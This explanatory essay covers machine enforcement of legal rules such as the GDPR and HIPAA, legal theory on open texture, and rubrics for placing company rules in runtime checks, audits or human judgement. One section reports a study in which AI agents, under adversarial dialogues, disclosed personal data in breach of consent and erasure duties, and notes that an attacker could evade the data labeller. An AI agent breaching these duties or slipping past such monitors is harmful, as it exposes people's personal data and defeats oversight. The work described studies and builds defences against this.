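In *Enforcing the GDPR*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić built an enforcer of this kind for web applications. It can delete data "zealously", as soon as the request arrives, or "lazily", after a fixed delay of up to 30 days. They consider zealous deletion closer to the spirit of the law, which requires erasure "without undue delay". Lazy deletion gives the company time to decide whether the request is valid, which rule 5 also requires. The later model by Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić lets the enforcer act without a triggering event as well as in response to one, which is necessary to enforce rule 5 if nothing else happens in the system on the last day.

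To delete Ana's data, the system also has to find it, so it gives every input an identifier and attaches the same identifier to anything computed from that input. To erase an input, it searches the database for the identifier and then notifies any company with which the application shared the data. A copy pasted into an email outside the system would carry no identifier, so the search would miss it.

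The team tested the system on a microblog, a conference manager and a health-records application. Code written specifically for privacy made up less than 10% of each. Ordinary requests took less than 75 milliseconds, although the applications spent most of that time waiting for the enforcer's decisions. On a website that tracks GDPR fines, 66% of the violations involve articles that the system at least partly covers. The system could have prevented at most that share, since many of those violations may involve parts of the articles that no program can check.

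An application can claim a legal ground other than consent, and the enforcer records the claim without checking whether it is true. An application that falsely claimed to have a contract with Ana could keep using her data unless she noticed and objected.

The group's next tool, WhyEnf, first tests whether a formula belongs to a class that it can enforce. No program can recognize every enforceable formula in this logic, so WhyEnf may reject some rules that a different enforcer could handle.

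### Four requirements, and the errors in DAPRECO

A formula can pass that test and still misstate the law, so Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić list four requirements for a legal rule that a program will enforce.

| Requirement | What it means | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable | Some enforcer can guarantee the rule, given the events it can block or cause | A tool such as WhyEnf |
| Instrumentable | The real system reports, blocks and causes those events as stated | A technical expert |
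| Faithful | The formula is an acceptable reading of the law, and each event has a precise, documented meaning | A legal expert, with a technical expert for the precision of the events |
| Understandable | Both kinds of expert can follow the formula after moderate training | Both |

They applied these requirements to DAPRECO, the most comprehensive formalization of the GDPR at the time. Robaldo and colleagues wrote its more than 900 formulas, which they said covered most of the regulation except articles 51 to 76. Legal experts had checked a small portion of the formulas.

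Article 7(1), which was in that portion, requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. In the DAPRECO version, this duty arises only if the consent and the use of the data happen at the same moment. If Ana consented in March and the company used her data in April, it would not have to be able to demonstrate her consent. Hublet and colleagues fixed this by putting ONCE in front of the consent. They also found that the formula linked the use of data to a purpose, whereas the law links it to consent, and that its record of consent didn't identify the company that received it.

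They reviewed the provisions that DAPRECO covers in seven articles and found many more problems, including unclear events, unused variables and wrong timing. They suggest that the lawyers missed the mistake in article 7(1) because nobody had documented what the events meant, and because DAPRECO's way of representing time was too complicated even for its creators to use properly.

No lawyers took part in the review, so the corrected formulas haven't met the third requirement either. The new version of article 7(1) requires proof only if the person consented at some point, so a company that relied on consent the person never gave would satisfy it. That case needs a separate rule, such as the consent formula above.

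Arfelt and colleagues made mistakes of this kind too. Under their rule on objections, a company may use someone's data if the person hasn't objected since the company claimed a legal ground. *Enforcing the GDPR* points out that a company could override an objection by claiming the same ground again.

### Finding breaches in an ordinary log

Arfelt and colleagues wanted to know how much of the GDPR an auditor could check from logs that companies already keep. Many of its 99 articles cover matters unrelated to what a company's systems do, such as supervisory authorities or the appointment of a data protection officer. Others regulate the content of a message. A program can check that the company answered someone's request for their data within 30 days, but a person has to judge whether the answer was adequate.

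They wrote formulas for duties in eight articles and found that two of these duties, both in article 5, can't be monitored. One is storage limitation, which forbids a company from keeping data longer than it needs. They wrote this as "the company eventually deletes whatever it collects", which is a liveness property, so no finite log can show a breach. A company could make the duty monitorable by setting a fixed retention period for each kind of data, but someone would have to decide how long is necessary.

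The other is data minimization, under which a company may collect only the data it needs. They tried expressing this as "the company eventually uses whatever it collects". This is another liveness property, and it is also too strict. An airline that asks for an emergency contact hopes never to use it, but still has a good reason to ask.

The researchers tested the remaining rules on the log of the Dreyer Foundation, which gives grants to support the legal and architectural professions. The log had 12,151 events from 587 applications between 2013 and 2015, before the GDPR applied. It didn't explicitly record consent or legal grounds, so they worked out what each type of entry meant in GDPR terms. For instance, they counted "application received" as consent because applicants couldn't submit the form without ticking a consent box.

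The monitor processed the log almost instantly and found 17 breaches:

- In seven cases, an applicant's account number was in the system before the foundation had approved the grant and had a reason to hold it.
- In one case, the foundation paid out a grant that the log never recorded as approved.
- Eight applicants withdrew their applications, but the foundation never deleted the data.
- One payment was recorded after the application had been marked complete, by which time the data should have been gone.

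The withdrawn applications are the most serious finding because they suggest that the foundation had no procedure for deleting them. The monitor may have missed similar breaches elsewhere because the researchers treated "complete" and the notice of rejection as proof of deletion. If the foundation closed a file but kept the data, the monitor would have reported no breach.

### HIPAA and the conditions a log can't settle

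*Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) translates into logic every part of HIPAA that deals with sending health information, and does the same for GLBA, a US law on financial privacy. The HIPAA part has 84 clauses, of which 58 permit disclosures, 7 restrict them and 19 make exceptions. A disclosure is lawful if at least one permitting clause allows it and no restricting clause forbids it, much as Cedar combines its "permit" and "forbid" rules.

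The translation exposed a loophole in GLBA. If a bank gives customer data to an unaffiliated company, that company may pass it on only to recipients the bank could lawfully have sent it to. But the restriction applies only to companies that received the data directly from a bank, so the next recipient can pass it to anyone.

Many of HIPAA's conditions depend on someone's purpose or belief. For example, a hospital may tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects the death resulted from a crime. A gate could require someone to confirm such conditions before each disclosure, but that might delay care in an emergency. DeYoung and colleagues therefore recommend assuming at the time of disclosure that these conditions hold and auditing them afterwards. They estimate that 17 of the 84 clauses would need no audit work for each disclosure, and another 30 would need only a little work by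 a trained non-expert. The other 37 would need more effort, often from doctors or lawyers.

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm for the audit. It uses the log to mark each condition as true, false or unknown, simplifies the rule accordingly, and returns the undecided part to be checked by a person or against a later log.

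Under a simplified privacy rule, a hospital may send a patient's health information only if the patient has already consented, or if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment. If the hospital sends Carla's list of medicines to Dr Baker and labels the purpose "trial screening", a program enforcing the rule can't determine whether that counts as treatment.

| Is Baker Carla's doctor? | Did Carla consent earlier? | What the algorithm returns |
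|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | "Is trial screening treatment?" |
| No | No | A breach |
| Yes or no | Yes | No breach |
| Yes | Unknown, because some records are missing | "Is trial screening treatment, or did Carla consent?" |

In the second and third rows, the uncertainty about treatment doesn't affect the result, so nobody has to resolve it. In the last row, the algorithm can run again on the remaining question when the missing records arrive. Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes and that answering the remaining question gives the same verdict as checking the original rule.

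They counted 881 conditions in the 84 clauses and classed 578, about two-thirds, as subjective, meaning they need human input. But with modest changes, such as standard message formats, hospitals could make 402 of those checkable by a program, leaving 176, or 20% of the total, that need human input.

If hospitals made those changes, the algorithm could settle every condition in 17 clauses, at least 80% of the conditions in another 24, and none in six. These figures count conditions in the text of the law, and Garg and colleagues had no data on how often each clause comes up. If most disclosures fell under a few clauses that depend on purpose, auditors would have far more to do than the 20% suggests.

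The algorithm is meant for audits, but it can also run as a live monitor if the rule contains no subjective conditions or future duties and the log of past events is complete. Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues note in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* that live monitoring saves time and memory, but that existing methods can handle fewer rules because they must store intermediate results.

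### Turning an AI agent's conversation into events

Standard message formats would remove most of HIPAA's subjective conditions, but AI agents use ordinary language. To monitor an agent, a program first has to label each message and tool call with its purpose and the kinds of personal data it contains. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* tests how much monitoring depends on these labels.

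The monitor checks four GDPR duties:

- **Consent:** personal data may be used for a purpose such as marketing only after the person has consented to it.
- **Purpose limitation:** every purpose must be on a list that the company has declared.
- **Data minimization:** a tool call may include only the kinds of data listed as necessary for its purpose.
- **Erasure:** after a person's erasure request, the agent may not disclose that person's identity.

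Arfelt and colleagues considered the third duty impossible to monitor. It can be checked here because someone has decided in advance which data each purpose requires. The fourth duty is narrower than rule 5. The monitor can enforce it by blocking messages, but it doesn't check that the company has deleted anything.

The monitor also records consent only when it comes from the application's consent form. If a user writes "I already agreed to marketing yesterday", the claim has no effect.

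The researchers tested four agents: a shopping assistant, an airline's customer-service agent, a clinical-records agent and one that checks new bank customers. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model by 2026 standards, and the researchers set them up never to refuse a request. Each agent faced 400 dialogues designed to make it break one of the duties. With perfect labels, the monitor blocked every breach without blocking any legitimate dialogue. Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that checks each message separately for personal data, let through nearly all the consent breaches because it keeps no record of whether the user has consented.

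The perfect score shows only that the program applies its four rules correctly. To test the effect of labelling errors, the researchers randomly deleted some labels for kinds of data. The second column below gives the share of attacks in which the unmonitored agent broke the rule, and the remaining columns give the share of those breaches that the monitor missed. The ranges cover the four agents.

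| Duty | Breaches without a monitor | Missed, 10% of labels deleted | Missed, 25% deleted | Missed, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 50–100% | 5–10% | 12–28% | 37–53% |
| Purpose limitation | 49–73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Data minimization | 42–90% | 2–3% | 8–24% | 20–45% |
| Erasure | 32–50% | 0–12% | 12–33% | 16–60% |

The researchers deleted only labels for kinds of data and left the purposes intact, so the zeros for purpose limitation don't show that this duty is easier to monitor. When they added wrong labels instead, the monitor also blocked legitimate dialogues, up to 16% of them at an error rate of 10% and up to 54% at 50%.

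Nobody knows where a real deployment would fall in this range. The labelling program in the study only matched text patterns, and the errors were random. Real errors would probably cluster, for instance in one language or an unusual address format. An attacker could also look for phrasings that the labeller misses.

A company can avoid some of these errors by relying less on labels. The monitor misses a consent breach when it fails to detect personal data in a tool call. But a marketing email always uses someone's address, so the company could require consent for every call to the marketing email tool, regardless of how the data is labeled.

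Even with better labels, it can be unclear what the law requires. To check their count of breaches, the researchers gave a language model the text of the GDPR articles and had it judge 251 of the breaches independently. Its judgments matched theirs in 99% of the data minimization cases but only 71% of the consent cases, mainly because it was unclear when consent is needed to use a customer-support channel for another purpose.

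## The case for leaving some rules to human judgement

In the disputed consent cases, the researchers had the facts but it was unclear what the law required, so better labels would not have settled them. Legal theorists have argued about this kind of doubt for decades, and some conclude that no program, however late it runs, can apply certain rules without turning them into different rules.

### A park and a railway station

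The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the standard example of a rule that needs human judgement in a lecture at Harvard in 1957. The rule forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. It plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that a general word must have a "core of settled meaning", because otherwise people couldn't communicate rules. A "penumbra of debatable cases" surrounds the core, and in those cases a judge has to consider what the rule ought to cover.

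Hart calls this feature open texture, a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), it arises because nobody can describe in advance every situation in which people might use a word. A city council could settle Hart's doubtful cases by writing a longer definition that allows bicycles and bans roller skates. But that definition wouldn't settle the case of a delivery robot if nobody on the council had imagined one.

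Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued that words alone do not settle even the easy cases. In his view, a rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers a noisy car because the car would defeat the rule's purpose, whether that is to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot. He asked whether the rule would also keep out a working army truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial.

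His other example is clearer. A law fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station, and the police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was sitting upright and gently snoring while he waited for a delayed train at 3 a.m. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. Fuller suggests that a judge could fine the man with the blanket, release the passenger and still be faithful to the law. A program with a perfect sleep detector would fine the passenger and release the man with the blanket.

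Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, sides with Hart on language. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle, and nobody would ask whether the rule bans a memorial bed of poppies. But Schauer thinks the debate is also about how closely a legal system should follow the letter of a rule when the result is bad, and systems can differ on that. A company can make the same choice for each of its rules. A gate suits rule 3 if the company wants the rule applied to the letter and accepts an occasional pointless delay, but not if it expects exceptions whenever the rule's purpose calls for them.

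Most people seem to want both a rule's text and its purpose to count. In the experiments reported in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, by Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, text influenced people's judgements more than purpose did. People relied more on purpose when they answered spontaneously and more on text when they reasoned analytically.

### Exceptions that nobody has written down

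Even a rule with clear words can have exceptions that nobody could list in advance, which lawyers call defeasibility. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case from 1889, Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. The statute on wills had exceptions for fraud, duress and incapacity, but none for murder. As Schauer points out, the majority and the dissent agreed that the text gave Palmer the property, but the majority refused to let him have it.

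In 1868 the US Supreme Court held that a statute against obstructing the mail did not apply to an officer who arrested a mail carrier. The jurist Samuel Pufendorf gave the much older example of a surgeon who performs an emergency operation in a town that forbids drawing blood in the streets.

Catala, the language for coding statutes, handles exceptions well, but only those that someone has written into the program. The New York judges added their exception after the killing. A programmer could now add "unless the heir killed the owner", but that wouldn't settle whether an heir who knew of someone else's plan and kept quiet should inherit.

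Rule 3 has the same weakness. Suppose a pipe bursts in the purchasing company's warehouse at night, and the agent proposes a 6,200-euro order for a pump. Everyone who could approve it is asleep, so the gate blocks the order and the warehouse floods. The company could add an exception for emergencies, but "emergency" is also vague, and a buyer who was late with an ordinary order might be tempted to use it.

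Silverman, who describes a coded version of the park rule, warns that further definition removes open texture only to some degree. People can make some concepts precise only by applying them to particular cases, often with the help of other vague concepts. The coded version couldn't handle Fuller's memorial because it had no way to distinguish a statue from an ordinary vehicle.

Checking at run time doesn't remove the difficulty, because although a gate can use more facts than a static check, someone still has to choose its test before the case arises. Even if the program learns from data which factors matter, a person or a procedure has to set the score at which it acts. So if a rule requires whoever applies it to consider anything that turns out to be relevant, a fixed test replaces it with a different rule. This argument is weaker against a language model, which can use facts that nobody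 listed, though its judgements may be unreliable.

### What it costs to decide early

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so a company may prefer a fixed test even if a person would decide some cases better. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats this as a question of cost. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, as with a speed limit. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", gets its content afterwards, when a court applies it to what a driver did. (A rule needn't be simple. It can have hundreds of clauses, as long as someone wrote them beforehand.)

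Rules typically take more work to write than standards, but standards take more work each time someone has to interpret or apply them. A rule therefore suits frequent, similar conduct, because the work of writing it is spread over many cases, while a standard suits conduct that is rare or varied.

Suppose the purchasing company wants to limit the gifts its buyers accept from suppliers. It could adopt a standard, "accept no gift that could improperly influence a purchase", or a rule, "accept no gift worth more than 50 euros". If F is the cost of writing the policy, c the cost of each decision and n the number of gifts, the total cost is

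F + n × c

Suppose the rule costs 4,000 euros to write, because someone has to study past gifts and consult the staff, and then costs 2 euros to apply to each gift. The standard costs 500 euros to write and 37 euros to apply to each gift, because a compliance officer has to look into each one.

| Number of gifts | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,040 euros | 1,240 euros |
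| 100 | 4,200 euros | 4,200 euros |
| 1,000 | 6,000 euros | 37,500 euros |

These figures don't include mistakes. The rule forbids a 60-euro retirement present from a supplier with no business pending but allows a 45-euro bottle of wine the night before the company awards a contract. Replacing a vague rule with a precise one usually leads to such mistakes, because the two never cover quite the same cases.

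Suppose each wrong decision costs 200 euros, and the officer gets 1% of gifts wrong while the rule gets 5% wrong. The cost per gift, including mistakes, is 39 euros under the standard and 12 euros under the rule, and the rule becomes cheaper at about 130 gifts. If the gifts vary so much that the rule gets 20% wrong, it costs 42 euros per gift and never becomes cheaper than the standard.

Costs also depend on how people respond. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily work out what it requires before they act, which favours the 50-euro rule. Almendares and Gilbert (2021) found in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* that standards have an advantage when enforcement is weak. If a government fails to enforce a rule, people learn fairly clearly that they can get away with breaking it. Under a standard, they can't be sure what the lack of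 enforcement means, so they may continue to comply.

Scholars disagree about how computers will affect the choice between rules and standards. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) expect the choice to disappear. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a very large set of simple commands, called micro-directives. A buyer whose supplier offered her lunch would get a message telling her whether to accept. In the gift example, a very detailed rule would then take less work to write and produce fewer mistakes. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* instead predicts that better legal search and prediction will make standards less uncertain, and therefore more attractive.

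Han and colleagues got accurate tax programs from language models, which suggests that detailed rules are becoming easier to write, at least where officials have already spelled out the steps. But a machine that writes micro-directives about gifts still needs a way to measure improper influence. Whoever chooses that measure decides the hard cases in advance, and the buyer at lunch sees only the resulting directive.

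### Precedent

A vague term can also become more precise as people apply it. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model drafts a legal analysis and a separate program verifies it. The paper uses the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent, in which each decision ranks the reasons for and against it, to show that open texture can shrink.

In their example, a court has held that a moped is a vehicle under the park rule. The court gave more weight to the moped's motor and its ability to reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians than to its recreational use. Later courts have to respect that ranking.

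| New case | Reasons | What precedent requires |
|---|---|---|
| Motorized scooter | Dangerous speed | It counts as a vehicle |
| Child's tricycle | Recreation, low speed | It doesn't count |
| Ambulance | Emergency use, which no court has weighed | The court may decide either way |

Once a court has decided about the ambulance, that question is settled too. Heydari and Leowald expect fewer questions to stay open as courts decide more cases, so that a program could check more of the law.

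The purchasing company could apply this to rule 6, on fairness. Whenever a manager decided whether it was fair to drop a supplier, she would record her reasons and how she ranked them. A gate could then apply her ranking to later cases with the same reasons and send her any case with a new reason. This seems the most practical of the replies to Hart, because it leaves fewer cases for a person to judge without requiring a complete definition of "fairly" at the start.

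But someone must still decide which reasons are present, such as whether a scooter limited to 15 kilometres an hour is dangerous. New reasons keep turning up. Courts also sometimes keep a standard open deliberately. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) discusses how the US Supreme Court has barred lower courts from turning some of its standards into rules. Coenen thinks the Court should do this only sparingly, because it loses the lower courts' help in refining the standard.

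Leaving a standard open also has drawbacks. Bernstein (2025) argues in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules* that the Supreme Court's standards often produce inconsistent and unworkable results, particularly in lower courts. Two managers might likewise give different answers to two suppliers in the same position.

A program can still help with cases left to human judgement. Heydari and Leowald propose that it check whether an argument addresses every required factor, in the right order and with valid steps between them. The company's software could keep a supplier's file open until the manager had written something about price, quality and delivery, but it could not assess whether her reasons were good.

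### Arguing about a rule, or breaking it

Another objection concerns the people subject to automatic enforcement. Under written law, a legislature enacts a rule, officials apply it, and an independent court makes the final decision on what it means. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, argues that code collapses these steps into one, because a programmer has to settle the meaning before the program can run. After that, the only exceptions that take effect are those written into the code. She says that code "freezes the future" because it can't adapt to circumstances the programmer didn't foresee.

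Suppose a supply contract requires "prompt" delivery, and the company's payment software deducts 10% if a delivery takes more than 48 hours. A storm closes the road and the goods take three days. A clerk might have accepted three days as prompt in that weather. The software deducts the money anyway, and the supplier has to find someone with the power to return it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare recipients' debts by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year, and left people whose earnings had varied to show that the result was wrong. Blycha and colleagues cite the royal commission's report on the scheme as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control.

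Even enthusiasts for automatic contracts have wanted to override them. Some users of Ethereum, a blockchain platform that runs such contracts, held that "code is law", meaning that the parties had agreed to whatever a contract's code did. Then an attacker exploited a flaw in TheDAO, a large investment fund. By that principle the flaw was part of the contract, but the community split the blockchain to undo the loss. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (Crafa, 2022) concludes that when large sums are at stake, nobody really accepts a security error as part of what they signed.

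Crafa and her colleagues designed Stipula, a contract language that lets a contract refer disputes to a person. In one sample contract, a customer pays in advance to try out a digital product. She must not publish her results during the trial, and the seller must answer her questions within 10 hours. Software can't reliably monitor either promise, so the contract names a human authority who can end the trial and award the money to whichever side was wronged. The code then transfers the money. Crafa suggests the same pattern for terms such as "good faith" and "diligent care". The authority in the sample contract has less discretion than a court, because it can give the remaining money to either side but can't divide it.

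Automatic enforcement can also make it impossible to break a rule for a good reason. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, mention GPS-controlled golf carts that cannot leave their designated path. If a player collapsed in the long grass, the driver of an ordinary cart would leave the path and explain afterwards. Ződi and Bódig hold that a norm guides people only if they can disobey it. The GPS cart's driver therefore isn't following a rule, and responsibility moves to the people who designed the cart and chose to use it.

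They still think that critics such as Hildebrandt exaggerate how new this is. Much modern law already consists of technical requirements, such as safety standards for buildings and vehicles, which control conduct tightly in advance and leave little room for dispute. That reply is fair for many company rules. A buyer who reaches the daily cap in rule 4 can ask her manager for an exception the same afternoon, but a family that loses a benefit payment may have no money for rent while it appeals.

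Hildebrandt accepts some coded rules but would keep them open to challenge in court, on grounds such as unreasonableness. She expects that this could cause a surge in lawsuits. Blycha and colleagues doubt that courts can keep up with AI agents, and want a way of applying the law that works "at the speed at which agents act". These positions are compatible if decisions made at that speed are provisional and someone can reverse them. If a payment can't be recovered, it would be safer to let a person hear the argument before the money is sent.

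### What European law reserves for people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article protects individuals, so it might cover a self-employed supplier whom the purchasing agent drops, but not a large corporation.

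It isn't always obvious whether a person has really made the decision. Hildebrandt asks whether a decision should count as automated if the official who signs it doesn't understand the software's output or has no power to depart from it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of the system. Under the text reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, providers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act doesn't generally require a person to make each decision, but two people must verify certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them.

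The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the obligations for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary purchasing agent would probably fall outside both annexes.

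### Whether reviewers catch the errors

These laws help only if the human reviewers notice when the machine is wrong. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Hildebrandt warns that this bias can influence the outcome even when a person formally makes the decision.

A system that is usually right can be harder to supervise, because people who trust a system more are less likely to notice when it fails. If the purchasing agent has proposed 500 sound orders in a row, a manager may well approve the next one without checking the vendor.

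Reviewers can miss errors even when finding them is their only task. Most of the law students who were willing to certify the Catala code had missed its reversed comparison sign. But the students were new to programming, and a manager reviewing a purchase has an easier job because she can often look up the order and the approval.

The purchasing company could run a similar test on its own staff by slipping a few orders with known faults into the queue and counting how many the managers stop. If they approve nearly all of them, the human review adds delay but little protection. The company might then do better letting the gate handle routine orders and giving its managers more time for the few that raise a new question.

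## Sorting rules by where they can be checked, and how many fall in each class

A company that wants an automated gate to handle routine orders and managers to handle unusual ones has to decide which rules each will check. Advocates of each method tend to argue from the rules that suit it: tax thresholds for coded law, spending caps for runtime enforcement and "good faith" for human judgement. Koch and others propose classifying each rule separately, by asking the same questions about every one. How much work each method then has depends on how many rules fall in each class, which several researchers have tried to count.

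### Koch's rubric

Koch first rewrites a requirement in a fixed form:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For rule 3, a is the acting party (the purchasing agent), x is the type of action (sending an order) and r is the protected resource or outside effect (a purchase that binds the company). The condition φ is that the order is above 5,000 euros and has no matching approval. The decision δ is to hold the order and ask a manager. The evidence to keep, ε, is the approval with a name and time, and o is the person accountable for the rule, perhaps the head of purchasing.

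Filling in the form can itself expose a problem with a rule. For example, Rule 6, on fairness, has no single action to put under x and no agreed condition to put under φ.

Koch then rates the requirement on six criteria. The table applies them to rules 3 and 6.

| Criterion | What favours a runtime check | Rule 3 | Rule 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | The company must prevent the harm before the action | Yes | Often no, since unfairness can build up over many decisions |
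| Observability | A program can read the necessary facts beforehand | Yes | Partly |
| Determinacy | The rule is crisp | Yes | No |
| Judgement | Applying the rule takes little social or ethical judgement | Yes | No |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Yes, once the vendor has accepted | Sometimes |
| Evidence | The log shows clearly what happened and who was responsible | Yes | No |

Koch's assessment of a rule produces a rating such as "high" or "low", but Koch sets no weights or pass mark for it. The rating helps the company assign the rule to system design, a runtime check, a later audit, or several of these. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.

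### Four questions

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose a shorter test, called ODTA after its four questions:

- **Observability:** Can a program observe the event before or at the moment of action?
- **Decidability:** Is the rule crisp enough to automate without unacceptable ambiguity?
- **Timeliness:** Can the program intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
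- **Attestability:** If enforcement is imperfect, can someone reconstruct the evidence later from logs or signatures?

(By "decidability" they mean something closer to determinacy.)

With each answer reduced to yes or no, the placement logic is:

runtime check, if O ∧ D ∧ T

audit first, if A ∧ ¬(O ∧ D ∧ T)

Two more classes are human judgement and design time. A rule needs human judgement if its meaning is contested or depends too much on context. A rule belongs to design time if the key facts cannot be observed at run time or recovered afterwards, so the company's only option is to choose its architecture, suppliers and procedures carefully.

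Here is how the six purchasing rules might come out:

| Rule | O | D | T | A | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate powers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the check precedes each change of permissions | Yes | Runtime |
| 2. Approved vendors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runtime |
| 3. Approval above 5,000 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runtime |
| 4. Daily cap | Only if one record covers every order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runtime, or audit if some orders bypass the gate |
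| 5. Deletion | Yes | Disputable | Yes, if the monitor can delete the data itself | Yes | Depends on the assessor |
| 6. Fairness | Partly | No | No | Partly | Human judgement, with periodic audit |

The formula makes rule 1 a runtime rule, even though a solver can settle it in advance. None of the four questions is about whether a static check could settle the matter sooner, and the design-time class is for rules that a gate can't handle. Koch and Wellbrock avoid this problem in their procurement example by labelling a limit on the agent's access "design-time plus runtime-enforceable", but the formulas don't produce that label. A company using the test should probably add a fifth question, "Can we settle this before the system runs?", and ask it first.

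A rule can fail even when it is sorted into the right class. Koch and Wellbrock describe an agent that reads an outdated vendor record and orders from an unapproved supplier because nothing checks the approved list when the order goes out. In another example, a blanket ban on unlisted vendors blocks a legitimate emergency purchase. An agent may also wait for an approval as required but record it without the approver's name, so nobody can confirm it later.

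To avoid the missing-name problem, Nian and colleagues list the minimum that a company should record for each risky action: whose authority the agent acted under, which version of the policy applied, what the relevant data looked like at the time, and a reference to the outside effect, such as the order number. They suggest measuring the quality of these records by the share of policies for which the records are enough to determine whether the system complied.

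*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) presents a similar scheme of five regions, which match how people have defined a policy to how a system could enforce it. It recommends hard mechanisms wherever the definition supports them, and methods without guarantees for fuzzy policies such as a ban on flattering the user.

### Two assessors, two answers

Nobody has validated Koch's rubric or the ODTA test empirically. Both papers work through a procurement example without running an experiment. Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that placement involves judgement and may vary with the domain and the company's risk tolerance. They leave for future work the question of whether different assessors reach the same results.

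Two assessors might disagree about Rule 5, which requires deleting data within 30 days of a valid request. One sees a deadline to track. The request arrives through a form and the monitor can delete the data, so he answers yes to every question and classifies the rule as one to check at run time. The other thinks the rule is too imprecise to automate, because someone has to decide whether the request is valid. That means confirming who sent it, and perhaps whether the company must keep an invoice with that person's name on it.

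They could resolve this by splitting the rule into a judgement about validity and a deadline for deletion. But assessors can also disagree about a single condition. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) had four language models from three companies label 832 separate conditions as either checkable by a fixed procedure or in need of judgement. In a duty to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, the deadline is checkable, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" needs judgement.

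Rhodes measured agreement with kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The models' kappa was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and from FINRA, which regulates US brokers. GPT-4o called 41 of these conditions checkable, while Llama called 145 of them checkable. At least one model dissented on 65% of the AI Act conditions and 52% of the FINRA ones. These models were old by late 2026, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later was even more inclined to call conditions checkable.

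A more detailed rubric is the obvious remedy, and Rhodes tried one, with a decision procedure and worked examples. Agreement on the regulatory text rose to between 0.55 and 0.69, but accuracy was 57.7% with the longer instructions against 88.8% without them. So even if future studies find that people trained in the ODTA test agree with each other, that won't be enough to show that they place rules correctly. (Rhodes's accuracy figures need some caution too, because a language model supplied the reference labels for the real regulations.)

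Rhodes's own method depends less on labels. If all the models label a condition checkable, the system writes the check and tests it. The check must read only data that the agent can't write, respond when testers change that data, and give the same answer when they reword the record. The models' unanimous choices were right 97% of the time on regulatory text but only 83% on a set of operational rules for agents, where the models tended to make the same mistakes. The tests removed most of the wrong choices but also rejected some good ones. A company could do much the same with its own rules by writing each check and trying to break it before deciding to check the rule in advance.

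### How many agent rules a program could enforce

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct count for AI agents. It reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for agent security and safety. Of these, 49 gave the agent no security or safety rules, and 19 gave only general goals, such as telling it to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the term. Together, these two groups make up 85% of the benchmarks. Seven had requirements precise enough to verify, and five were unclear.

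The missing rules couldn't simply be filled in. In one benchmark for sales software, no single rule would fit both a task that expects the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer is "qualified" and another that expects it to answer a nearly identical question.

Hong and colleagues therefore took two of the benchmarks with precise rules, one for an airline's customer-service agent and one for a voice assistant in a car. They added a third benchmark, for an agent that handles medical records. It had no precise rules, so they had language models write some. One model wrote 50 requirements when asked for verifiable rules, and 38 more came from a sample of a much larger automated hazard analysis.

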